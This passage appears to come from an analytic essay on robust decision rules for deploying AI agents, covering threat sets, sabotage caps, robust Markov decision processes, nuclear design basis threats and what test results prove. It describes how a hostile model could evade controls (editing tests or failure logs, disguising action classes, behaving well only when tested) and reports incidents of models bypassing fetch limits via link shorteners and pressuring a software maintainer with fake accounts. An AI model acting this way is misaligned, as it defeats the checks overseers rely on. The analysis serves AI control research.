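Much of this reasoning applies to prompt injection, because it resembles the attacks that Raff and colleagues consider realistic. Limiting an agent's permissions may be an easier way to protect it than building a model that nobody can fool. The reasoning fits a misaligned model poorly. Outside attacks are rare partly because attackers need access and a motive, but a misaligned agent has its own motive and is given access to do its job. If every copy of the model shares the same aims, p might be close to zero or close to one, and an average between the two would be misleading.

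#### Guarantees that nobody can provide

Some alignment researchers object more broadly that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible to solve. In machine learning this is close to a theorem. If an opponent may choose the correct answer to every question a system hasn't yet seen, no learning method can guarantee good predictions, because the examples the system has seen contain no information about those answers. A company that insists on correct code whatever the model's aims may find that no design can meet that requirement.

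The objection is weaker when the company asks for a more limited guarantee. The company can cap spending without predicting what the model will do. A system can also be guaranteed to do nearly as well, over many decisions, as the best strategy on a fixed list, even if an opponent chooses the questions. So it can make sense to demand a guarantee that limits the damage and to rely on ordinary testing for the quality of the work.

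### Costs outside the formula

The price of robustness compares two designs on the assumption that people use both as intended. But people may turn off a tiresome safeguard, as they did with permission prompts in a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions, or move their work to a product with weaker safeguards.

This can reverse the ranking of designs. In the billing example, sealed access guarantees 20 units and gated access risks a loss of 20. Suppose that a share s of the work moves from the sealed agent to an unrestricted one and that payoffs scale with the amount of work. The worst outcome is then

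20(1 − s) − 900s = 20 − 920s.

If staff bypass sealed access for more than about 4 per cent of the work, its worst outcome is worse than that of gated access that everybody follows. Gated access also loses its guarantee when staff bypass it. If they did so for a quarter of the work, its worst outcome would fall from −20 to −240. The company would need to know which design its staff are more likely to bypass. If they turn to an outside tool, the company may also lose the logs that would have shown what the agent did.

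Caution also takes staff away from other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a push to strengthen the company's defences that began in April 2026, before that summer's incidents became public. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. Three months from each engineer would total about 38 years of work. Researchers also moved from training new models to safeguards and security. None of this would appear in a comparison of how many tasks an agent completes with and without a restriction.

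Some of the lost work may itself be safety research. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. Such tests are one way to find out how dangerous a model is, so the pause delayed evidence that might have justified loosening or tightening restrictions.

Pauses can also produce safety benefits that the formula misses. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems, including tasks that models could cheat on, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. However, human reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than necessary and the company got little protection from the monitoring it had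 paid for in those cases.

### Guarding by action

A company can avoid much of the cost by applying the strictest checks only to actions that could do lasting harm. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions worth $1 each, and each review costs $0.60. Reviewing every action costs $600, or 60 per cent of the value. If only 2 per cent of the actions could do lasting harm, reviewing those 20 costs $12, or 1.2 per cent of the value.

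The saving is justified because a review is worth its cost only if the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm exceeds $0.60, assuming the reviewer catches every mistake. The chance has to exceed 12 per cent for an action that costs $5 to undo, but only about one in 83,000 for an irreversible action that could lose $50,000.

Anthropic used a similar division of labour when it searched its records for further break-ins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million (1.9 per cent) to Claude for closer review. The search came too late to prevent anything, but it shows that only a small share of transcripts may need close review. Selecting the wrong transcripts, however, can leave break-ins undetected. An earlier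 search covered only about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it missed a set in which Claude did have access, including the record of a fourth break-in.

Setting safeguards by class of action works only if the model can't disguise an action's class. In the example, selective review saves $588 per 1,000 actions. If a disguised action that got through caused a $50,000 loss, one in every 85,000 actions would be enough to cancel the saving.

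Models have already got around such classifications without being hostile. Anthropic had limited its models' web-fetching tool, partly to stop them from sending harmful commands to websites. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 got around the limits with link shorteners. A rule based on a link's visible address can't work if the address hides where the link leads. In the police tip case, the model didn't need to hide what it was doing, because its instructions prohibited entering personal data, creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

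The classification therefore has to depend on what an action can do, not on how the model describes it. If deleting a record requires a key that only the reviewer holds, the agent can't delete it by describing the deletion as routine maintenance. Sequences of actions are harder to classify. An agent could shorten how long a company keeps its backups, wait for the old ones to expire, and then overwrite the live data. The setting can be changed back at first, and overwritten data can be restored as long as a backup exists, but the two actions together destroy the data permanently.

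To guard against this, the company could treat an action as irreversible whenever it can't classify the action confidently. If that added 100 actions to the original 20, the reviews would cost $72, or 7.2 per cent of the value of the work.

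## How can the threat set be made smaller without losing the guarantee?

Reviewing only the dangerous actions works because it limits what a hostile model can do without a reviewer's consent. A company can put the same kind of limit into the robust calculation. If it can rule out some of the worst combinations of events, it gives up less usefulness guarding against the rest. The strength of the remaining guarantee depends on why the company ruled those combinations out.

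### A cap on sabotaged actions

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each of which earns 1 unit if it is sound and loses 3 if the model sabotages it. If the threat set lets the model sabotage everything, the worst case is −300. A company following maximin then leaves the agent switched off and gives up the 100 units an aligned model would earn. If at most k actions can go wrong, the worst case is

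(100 − k) − 3k = 100 − 4k.

With a cap of 5, the company is guaranteed at least 80 units. It breaks even with a cap of 25, so the cap doesn't have to be very tight. An aligned model still earns 100, minus the cost of enforcing the cap.

This budget, like the purchasing company's spending controls, holds against a hostile model only if the model can't influence whatever enforces it. A separate program might test each result and stop the agent after the fifth failure. If the agent can edit the tests, or the log in which the program counts failures, the model can sabotage any number of actions and the worst case is −300 again.

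The figure of 80 also depends on somebody finishing the work after the stop. If nobody does, a hostile model would sabotage its first five actions, leaving the company with −15 and 95 actions undone. A company using maximin would then leave the agent off, while one maximising expected value would still deploy it unless it thought the model was more than about 87 per cent likely to be hostile.

Testing every result may be too expensive. Suppose the company instead checks each action with a probability of 20 per cent and stops the agent at the first sabotage it finds. A model that sabotages every action would then spoil five on average, including the one that is caught. This is not a strict cap, because the model has a 33 per cent chance of spoiling more than five, but it has only a 0.4 per cent chance of spoiling more than 25. These probabilities hold even against a hostile model, because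 the company chooses at random which actions to check, but they fail if the model can tell in advance which ones will be checked.

### Sequences in which every step can go wrong

The 100 actions were independent pieces of work, but an agent's early actions often determine what it can do later. The standard model for such sequences is the Markov decision process. In each period the decision maker sees the current state and picks an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) values a plan by its expected total reward, with later rewards multiplied by successive powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

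The best plan can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which people often estimate badly (El Ghaoui and Nilim, 2005). A robust planning method therefore uses a set of possible probabilities to find the plan with the best worst case over that set.

This is easiest to compute if the set is rectangular, which means that what goes wrong in one state has no bearing on what can go wrong in another. Iyengar and, separately, El Ghaoui and Nilim developed the theory for such sets in 2005. In the simplest version, each action in each state also has its own independent set of probabilities, P(s, a). The value of a state s is then

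v(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)v(s′)].

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, assumed known for simplicity, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The planner finds the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, using the values of the possible next states. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* notes that the classical algorithms for ordinary Markov decision processes extend to this case.

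The guarantee covers any combination of failures in the set, including combinations that could never happen together. Suppose a job passes through two outside systems. Each stage succeeds with probability 0.9 if its system is sound and 0.5 if someone has tampered with it. The finished job is worth 100, and attempting it costs 30. A rectangular set has to allow for tampering in both systems, so the worst expected payoff is

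100 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 30 = −5,

and the company turns the job down. If it knows that nobody could have tampered with more than one of the systems, the worst expected payoff is 100 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 30 = 15. The rectangular set makes the company give up a job worth 51 on average when both systems are sound. On the other hand, a company that wrongly assumed only one system could be affected would lose 5 on average if an attacker had reached both.

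### Linking what can go wrong

Links between the uncertain probabilities can improve the guarantee a great deal. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good state, worth 1, with probability p, and the second leads there with probability 1 − p. If the agent doesn't reach the good state, it reaches a bad one, worth 0. The probability p could be anything from 0 to 1.

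If the threat set lets the two actions' success probabilities vary independently, the worst case is that neither action ever leads to the good state, so no plan guarantees anything. If the set keeps the link between those probabilities, the agent can choose by coin toss each time and reach the good state half the time on average, whatever p is. Always choosing the same action would still guarantee nothing.

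This set links the actions within each state but doesn't link different states to each other, which makes it "s-rectangular". The coin toss protects the company only if an adversary must choose p before seeing the result. Grand-Clément also warns that randomised plans can be hard to explain to the people who have to use them. For instance, a hospital might struggle to justify choosing a treatment at random.

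Links between different states are much harder to handle. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) shows that for general sets, even finding the worst case of a single fixed plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time. The best plan may also have to depend on everything that has happened so far, because earlier failures give information about what can still go wrong.

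According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), finding the best plan is strongly NP-hard even when the set is convex, which usually makes optimisation easier. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, conclude that only s-rectangular models are tractable in full generality. Other sets can be tractable if the problem has a suitable structure. For example, *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes sets that link the probabilities in some states and leave the other states independent.

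A cap on sabotage links the steps too, since the model can sabotage the sixth action only if it left at least one of the first five alone. But this link is cheap to handle if the company sees each sabotage as it happens. It can add the number of sabotaged actions so far to the description of the state. With 100 steps and a cap of 5, there are then at most 600 combinations of step and count, and the planner can again work through them one at a time. If the sabotage stays hidden, the company doesn't know the count and can't use this shortcut. (Grand-Clément's notes cover a related set that limits how many states can depart from their expected behaviour. It has the name "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice".)

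### Sets built from past records

A company may have no physical reason to rule anything out but still have plenty of data. In *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014) use a statistical test to turn data into an uncertainty set. They keep every probability distribution that the test would not reject given the data, then build a set that protects against all of them.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the sample is good enough for the set to work. The set works if a plan that respects a limit throughout the set also respects it in practice with probability at least 1 − ε. The set can be small because it doesn't have to contain a share 1 − ε of all possible outcomes. The plan can still respect the limit under many outcomes outside the set.

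A simplified calculation for the 100 actions shows how data shrink the set. Suppose an agent's honest mistakes also cost 3 each, and that the agent made mistakes in 2 per cent of its past actions. Pearson's chi-squared test, one of the tests Bertsimas and colleagues use, does not reject a true mistake rate p at α = 10 per cent as long as

N(p − 0.02)² / [p(1 − p)] ≤ 2.71,

where N is the number of recorded actions. The company then plans for the highest p that satisfies this. (With only 50 records the test is rough.)

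| Recorded actions (N) | Mistakes | Highest mistake rate not rejected | Worst expected value of 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 8.5% | 66 |
| 500 | 10 | 3.3% | 87 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2.4% | 91 |

At the observed rate, 100 actions would be worth 92 on average. With 5,000 records, the company's worst case is barely below 92, and even with 50 records it is far better than −300.

Data can also show which things go wrong together. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated a market with ten assets and gave each method 500 past returns. They measured each portfolio by the loss it would not exceed nine times out of ten. A set built from each asset's record separately led to a portfolio of a single asset, with a loss of 1.1 per cent on this measure. Two sets built from the assets' joint record led to portfolios with losses of about 0.4 per cent.

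If a company tries several such sets and keeps the one with the most attractive result, the chance that its guarantee is false may be much higher than α. Keeping only the overlap of two valid sets can also invalidate the guarantee. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest building the sets from one half of the data and choosing between them with the other half. For an AI deployment, a company therefore shouldn't pick its threat set by seeing which one permits the design it already wanted.

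The guarantee also assumes that the records are independent draws from the distribution that will apply in future. If a misaligned model behaves well only while the company collects data, the true worst case is −300 in all three rows of the table.

### Distributions near the record

Another way to use a record is to allow for every distribution within some distance of it. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) uses the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. The threat set is then a ball around the record, with a radius the company chooses.

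For the agent with a 2 per cent mistake rate, the average value of an action is 0.92. A sound action and a sabotaged one are 4 units apart, so a radius of 0.05 allows sabotage to replace sound work in another 1.25 per cent of actions. This lowers the average to 0.87. More generally, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that for a broad class of problems the worst expected loss is at most

average loss in the record + steepness × radius,

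where steepness is the fastest rate at which the loss can grow as outcomes move away from the record. The formula also shows when robustness costs nothing. If the steepness is the same for every design, the extra term is the same for all of them. When the formula is exact, the company then chooses the design it would have chosen without any protection.

A ball would need a radius of 3.92 to include a model that sabotages everything, and its worst case would then be −3 per action, the same as with no data. This method therefore shrinks the threat set only by excluding large changes in behaviour.

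Some other measures of distance exclude more than the company may realise. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021) note in *Robust Satisficing* that the φ-divergences, a popular family of measures, provide no protection if the true distribution includes outcomes that never appeared in the record. If the record contains no sabotage, a set defined by a φ-divergence therefore excludes sabotage, while a Wasserstein ball can include it.

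Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a formula for how large the set's radius must be to contain the true distribution with a chosen level of confidence. Like the statistical tests, it requires independent samples. The two approaches are closely related, since *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (2014) proves that any set of distributions with this kind of guarantee is the confidence region of some statistical test. The formula needs a lot of data when many quantities are uncertain. With ten uncertain quantities and a large sample, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as many records. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find the resulting sets too conservative in practice and recommend choosing the radius by testing it on the data. This usually gives better results, but the company can no longer quote the original guarantee.

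If the loss grows with the square of the distance from the record, even a tiny ball has an infinite worst case, because an adversary can move a very small probability very far and the loss grows faster than the probability shrinks. As with any unlimited loss, the company has to put a physical limit on the damage before the calculation is useful.

### Protection that weakens gradually

An ordinary threat set gives no guarantee just outside its edge. Long, Sim and Zhou replace the edge with a slope. Their decision maker first sets a target that she would find acceptable, and then looks for the choice that misses it by as little as possible as the world departs from the expected case. In terms of usefulness, the rule is to minimise k subject to

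target − expected usefulness ≤ k × distance

for every possible distribution. They call k the fragility of the choice.

The billing company from earlier can use this rule. Let the distance be the probability that its model is not aligned, and suppose the company is willing to give up 25 of the 100 units an aligned model could deliver, so its target is 75. Sealed access delivers only 30 with an aligned model and fails at once. For the other two designs, the fragility works out as the target minus the worst outcome, which is 975 for open access and 95 for gated access. The company chooses gated access, and its expected payoff is never below

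75 − 95 × (probability that the model is not aligned).

| Target | Fragility of open access | Fragility of gated access | Fragility of sealed access | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 930 | 50 | 10 | Sealed |
| 75 | 975 | 95 | misses the target | Gated |
| 90 | 990 | misses the target | misses the target | Open |

With this simple measure of distance, the rule amounts to applying maximin to the designs that meet the target. The company decides how much usefulness it will give up for robustness, then gets as much protection as it can within that limit. I think many managers would find this easier than choosing the radius of a ball, and Long and colleagues make a similar argument. The danger is that an ambitious target can lead the company to choose a risky design, as in the last row, where it chooses open access despite a possible loss of 900.

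The guarantee is also weak against the strongest adversary. If the model is certainly adversarial, the guaranteed value is only −20, which is already the worst outcome of gated access. The method is better suited to conditions that drift from the record than to an opponent who can move as far from it as possible.

Still, the lack of a fixed boundary can prevent a serious mistake. In one of Long and colleagues' examples, a company supplies several locations. Ordering a unit in advance costs 1, and an emergency delivery costs 2. Suppose ten locations might each need one unit, and the uncertainty set caps total demand at four. The robust solution is to order nothing, because stock at one location is useless if the demand arises at another. The company then pays at most 8, compared with 10 for stocking every location. But if all ten locations turn out to need a unit, it pays 20. Under the satisficing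 rule, the company would spend some of its cost budget on stock spread across the locations. Shrinking the uncertainty set can therefore lead a company to buy no protection, which leaves it badly exposed if the set turns out to be too small.

Satisficing can lead to a choice that robust optimisation wouldn't make for any size of set, as an example in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) shows. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) extends satisficing by limiting how far the actual result can miss the target, whereas the original version limits how far the average result can miss it. *Iterative Robust Satisficing* extends the idea to neural networks, training them to reach a target accuracy on familiar data while losing accuracy as slowly as possible when the data change.

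### Using advice without trusting it

A company can also keep a threat set of any size and limit how far it acts on the model's output. The simplest illustration is the ski-rental problem, in which a skier has to decide whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how long the season will last. A company faces the same decision if a server costs $1 a day to rent or $100 to buy, and it doesn't know how many days it will need the server.

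Without advice, the company can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100, which guarantees that it never pays more than twice what it would have paid with perfect foresight. If it instead relies on an AI's prediction of how long it will need the server, it loses that guarantee. When the AI predicts a short need and the company ends up renting for 10,000 days, it pays 100 times what it needed to.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, the corrected version of a 2018 paper) uses a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a lower λ means more trust in the prediction. The company buys on day 100λ if the prediction is 100 days or more, and waits until day 100/λ to buy if the prediction is shorter.

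If λ = 0.2 and the AI predicts a long need, the company rents for 19 days and buys on day 20, for a total of $119. If the prediction is right, this is 1.19 times the lowest possible cost. If the need ends on day 20, the company has paid almost six times the $20 that renting throughout would have cost. If the AI predicts a short need but the need continues, the company buys on day 500 and pays $599 instead of $100, again almost six times the lowest possible cost.

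In general, the cost is at most 1 + λ times the minimum when the advice is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times the minimum whatever the advice is. The last column of the table comes from a version of the rule that picks the buying day at random.

| λ | Cost ratio if the advice is right | Worst cost ratio | Ratio if the advice is right, using a random day with the same worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
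| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.22 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 | 1.09 |

At λ = 1 the company ignores the AI's prediction and buys on day 100. Lowering λ to 0.5 reduces the first ratio by 0.5 and raises the worst ratio by 1. Lowering λ further to 0.2 reduces the first ratio by another 0.3 but raises the worst ratio by another 3.

No fixed rule can do better, as Wei and Zhang (2020) prove in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*. Suppose the AI predicts a very long need. To stay within 1 + λ times the minimum cost if the prediction is right, the company must buy by about day 100λ. An adversary can then end the need on the day the company buys. The company has paid about 100 + 100λ when 100λ would have been enough, which is 1 + 1/λ times the minimum. Wei and Zhang also prove that the random version can't be improved when the purchase price is large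 compared with the daily rent.

The random version is cheaper at every level of worst-case protection, but its guarantee covers only the average cost, and an adversary who could see the chosen day in advance would defeat it. The fixed rule's guarantee holds even if the AI knows the rule and how long the need will actually last.

Other problems have milder trade-offs. When a computer has to run two jobs of unknown length and finish them as early as possible on average, Wei and Zhang give a rule that is perfect if the predicted lengths are right and at most twice the minimum if they are wrong. With 100 jobs, however, any rule that is perfect under correct predictions can be 100 times the minimum under false ones. A company that accepts 10 per cent more than the minimum when predictions are correct might do far better when they are false. The rule Wei and Zhang cite from Kumar and colleagues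 then stays within 12 times the minimum, and Wei and Zhang's bound rules out only guarantees below about 2.2 times.

Advice that includes a probability can also help, because a plain prediction that the need will exceed 100 days doesn't distinguish a 51 per cent chance from a 99 per cent chance. *Optimal Algorithms for Ski Rental with Soft Machine-Learned Predictions* (2019) lets the skier use the probability and bounds the cost when that probability is wrong.

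A hostile adviser can still exploit whatever trust the company gives it. With λ = 0.2, it could make the company pay almost six times the minimum for every server, and the guarantee limits only this ratio, not the total spent. The guarantee also holds only if the company makes the purchases itself, because an AI that could buy the servers could ignore λ.

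## What evidence justifies leaving a threat out?

If the billing company dropped the adversarial model from its threat set, it would move from sealed to gated access and cut its price of robustness from 70 units to 20. If the exclusion were wrong, the company would lose 20 units instead of earning 20 with sealed access. It therefore needs a reason for the exclusion that would also persuade someone who doesn't benefit from it.

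The company could argue that the model lacks the ability, access, or inclination to do harm, or that someone would stop the model before it had acted often enough to matter. Each argument needs a different kind of evidence.

| Ground for exclusion | Evidence that would support it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model tries hard at the harmful task, with good tools and a large budget, and fails | A newer version succeeds, or the model failed on purpose |
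| Access | A tester attempts the forbidden action with the agent's own credentials, and the system refuses | The model finds a route nobody knew about, or persuades a person to open one |
| Inclination | The model behaves well when it has a real-looking chance to do harm | The model recognises the test |
| Time | In drills, staff detect and stop a staged attack before it does serious damage | The real attack is faster, or a single action is enough |

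### The nuclear industry's design basis threat

Nuclear regulators have to make a similar choice. No power station could hold off an army, so regulators decide which attackers a station must be able to defeat, and they call the resulting description a design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such threats in its rules since 1979 and requires operators to defend against them "with high assurance".

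Under the American rule, 10 CFR 73.1, operators must prepare for well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed. According to eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, these attackers may arrive in several groups through several entrances, with explosives, silenced automatic weapons and help from an insider who knows the site. Operators must also prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water, a threat from their own staff, and a cyber attack. Some licensees are exempt from the vehicle bomb requirement, so the list varies with the type of site. The rule assigns no probabilities to these attackers, so it is much like an uncertainty set in robust optimisation.

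A 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, explains how a country should draw up such a list. The operator can comment, for instance on what a measure would cost, but an authority appointed by the state makes the final decision. The state also sets a level of capability above which it takes over the main responsibility for the response, so it has to plan for attackers too strong for the operator's list.

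The IAEA lets the authority exclude an attacker who couldn't do unacceptable damage, or who has neither the motive nor the intention to try. But it urges caution about excluding a highly capable attacker just because they seem to lack a motive. The authority must record its reasons and reconsider them when relevant new information arrives. Even where an attack would do less harm, the IAEA suggests considering a full design basis threat if an attacker is highly capable and has unknown intentions, which is a fair description of a frontier AI model.

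The IAEA does not accept existing defences as a reason to leave a threat out, because an operator might later remove a defence that no listed threat requires. Suppose the billing company left out the adversarial model because its reviewers would catch any sabotage. A year later, a manager looking for savings could cut the reviewers, arguing that no threat in the set requires such careful review.

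A company therefore shouldn't remove a hostile model from the threat set because access is limited or staff can stop an attack in time. It should count these safeguards when estimating how much damage the model could do under a given design. For example, the payoff of −20 for gated access is already based on the assumption that reviewers are competent. The company can still rule out particular acts, such as deleting live data, as long as the design keeps the barrier that prevents them. To leave out the hostile model altogether, it needs evidence about the model's ability or inclination to do harm.

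#### Where the comparison breaks down

No public authority decides which threats a company must plan for when it deploys a billing agent. The company decides for itself, and it gets a more useful agent if it leaves threats out. It could copy part of the nuclear arrangement by giving the final say to someone outside the project. The state's role is harder to copy. No police force is ready to respond if a billing agent exceeds the company's assumptions, so the company and its customers would bear the damage.

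American nuclear operators have to plan for an insider, but they rarely have to fear that all their guards will turn against them on the same day. Copies of one AI model might, since they share whatever aims the model has. But the company can run the model thousands of times, erase its memory and examine its internal workings, which no nuclear operator can do with a guard.

Nuclear security and AI probably differ most in the pace of revision. IAEA suggests a review about every 12 to 18 months, with an extra one after an event that changes the threat or a change in the law or at the site. Urgent changes can come sooner. NRC issued orders in April 2003, and its *Design Basis Threat* later turned similar requirements into a general rule. For AI models, even 12 months between reviews may be far too long.

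### Ability evidence expires

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks (cyber ranges). In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

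A company with a well-defended network might have concluded that no model could break into it. By May, a newer version of the same model had become the first to complete both of the ranges AISI then had. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on that range every time. The network had stronger security controls, and its builders hadn't planted a way in.

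AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was actively defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra starting access. A company with alert defenders might still have kept them out. But Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". One OpenAI model had no successes and a later one succeeded in every completed run, so a company can't count on seeing a gradual rise in success rates first.

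Different tests of the same model can also support different conclusions. In September the security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on "Hard" challenges rose from 17 to 39 per cent, but neither model solved any "Elite" ones. A company that read only the Elite result could have excluded GPT-6 Astra as a threat to hardened systems, less than three months before AISI published its result. The two findings are compatible because the tests differ, but they show how narrow a claim that a model can't do something has to be.

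OpenAI instead put the burden of proof on leaving a threat out. In August it said it "cannot rule out" that its coming Astra model could find and exploit serious flaws in many hardened systems without human help. It had not shown that the model could do this, but it strengthened its tests of safeguards and security.

#### Setting an expiry date

AISI also estimates how fast models are improving. It tracks the length of the tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

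Suppose an attack on a company's systems would take an expert 16 hours, and the company's current model can manage 2-hour tasks. Models would have to manage tasks eight times as long to carry out the attack, a gap of three doublings.

| Improvement needed | Time left if ability doubles every 8 months | Time left if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4.7 months |
| 4 times | 16 months | 9.4 months |
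| 8 times | 24 months | 14.1 months |

AISI's revision alone would have brought this company's expiry date forward by about ten months. At the faster rate, models would improve 6- to 14-fold between nuclear-style reviews held every 12 to 18 months.

These dates are rough, since AISI calls such measures inexact predictors. They are also too late if the company fears a hostile model, which may not need to succeed 80 per cent of the time. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Even ten failures in ten attempts don't show that a model can't succeed, because one with a true success rate of 26 per cent would fail all ten about one time in twenty.

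The token budget matters as well. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, but AISI gave some models up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. An exclusion should therefore name the model version, tools, number of attempts and token limit used in the test. It should lapse if the deployed agent has more tools, attempts or tokens, and with every new model version, whatever the date. Bergemann and colleagues' model of hidden abilities implies that the company also needs some reason to think the AI model was trying during the test.

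### Barriers that depend on ability

Whether a model has access seems easier to establish, because a tester can attempt the forbidden action, but the test covers only the routes the tester thinks of. In Zero Energy, the two OpenAI models found routes that AISI had not put there. A claim that a model can't reach something often depends on the model being unable to break the barrier, so the evidence can expire in the same way.

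A model can also try to get access through people. According to AISI (2026), during its cyber tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to software that outsiders maintained, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm. But the billing company's gated access relies on the same kind of human approval, and a list of the agent's permissions wouldn't show that the agent could try to get around it this way.

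To argue from time, the company has to compare the speed of an attack with the speed of its own response. IAEA's attack scenarios include the attacker's likely path, the time needed to get past each barrier and the chance of detection along the way. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, in as little as five hours.

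Suppose staff need an hour to shut an agent off once they notice an attack. If the attack takes five hours, they have to notice it within four. If they check the logs once a day, the chance that a check falls in those four hours is 17 per cent. If they check every hour and each check has a 50 per cent chance of catching the attack, they would stop it in time in 94 per cent of cases. If a later model could complete the attack in two hours, that figure would drop to 50 per cent with the same procedures.

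The 94 per cent figure also assumes that the checks are independent, but a model that knows how to fool the first check will probably fool the next three. And if a single action does the damage, such as publishing a password, later checks can't prevent it.

### What good behaviour in tests can prove

A model that can do harm, and has the access its job requires, may still have no tendency to do so. Developers look for evidence of this in alignment evaluations, which give a model opportunities to misbehave and record what it does. The evidence is weak if the model can tell it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

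A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on that suspicion. Anthropic tells its models to behave consistently whether or not they think someone is testing them. When it audited Mythos 5.2, it checked the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43 per cent of transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

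Believing that it is in a test can make a model behave better or worse. A hostile model would behave better, to pass the test. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the July incident in simulation, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. In that case the belief made harmful action easier. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model's answers about what it would do are therefore also poor evidence of its inclinations.

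Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour is less informative if the model thought this. A company that relies on ordinary alignment tests can therefore add a model to its threat set much more confidently than it can remove one.

### Tests that a model cannot tell from real work

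Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen show how good behaviour in tests could be stronger evidence that an AI is aligned. In their model, a misaligned AI gains R if the designer deploys it and it does harm, loses 1 if it does the job properly after deployment, and gets 0 if the designer never deploys it. The designer can't punish the AI or restrict what it does. If the AI knows when it is being tested, it behaves well until deployment and then does harm, so passing the tests is no evidence that it is aligned.

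Chen and colleagues then let the designer erase the AI's memory after each test and make the tests look exactly like the real job. The AI can no longer save its bad behaviour for the real job. It can only pick one probability, h, of doing the job properly, and that probability applies to tests and real work alike. If the designer deploys it only after it passes all N tests, its expected payoff is

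hᴺ × [R(1 − h) − h].

The first factor is the chance of passing every test, and the bracket is the average payoff after deployment. A model that always behaves well passes but loses 1, while one that always misbehaves never gets deployed. The payoff is highest at

h = [N/(N + 1)] × [R/(R + 1)].

The table uses this formula to work out how often a misaligned AI would get through.

| Number of hidden tests (N) | Chance of passing all if R = 1 | Chance of passing all if R = 9 |
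|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 13% |
| 50 | practically zero | 0.2% |

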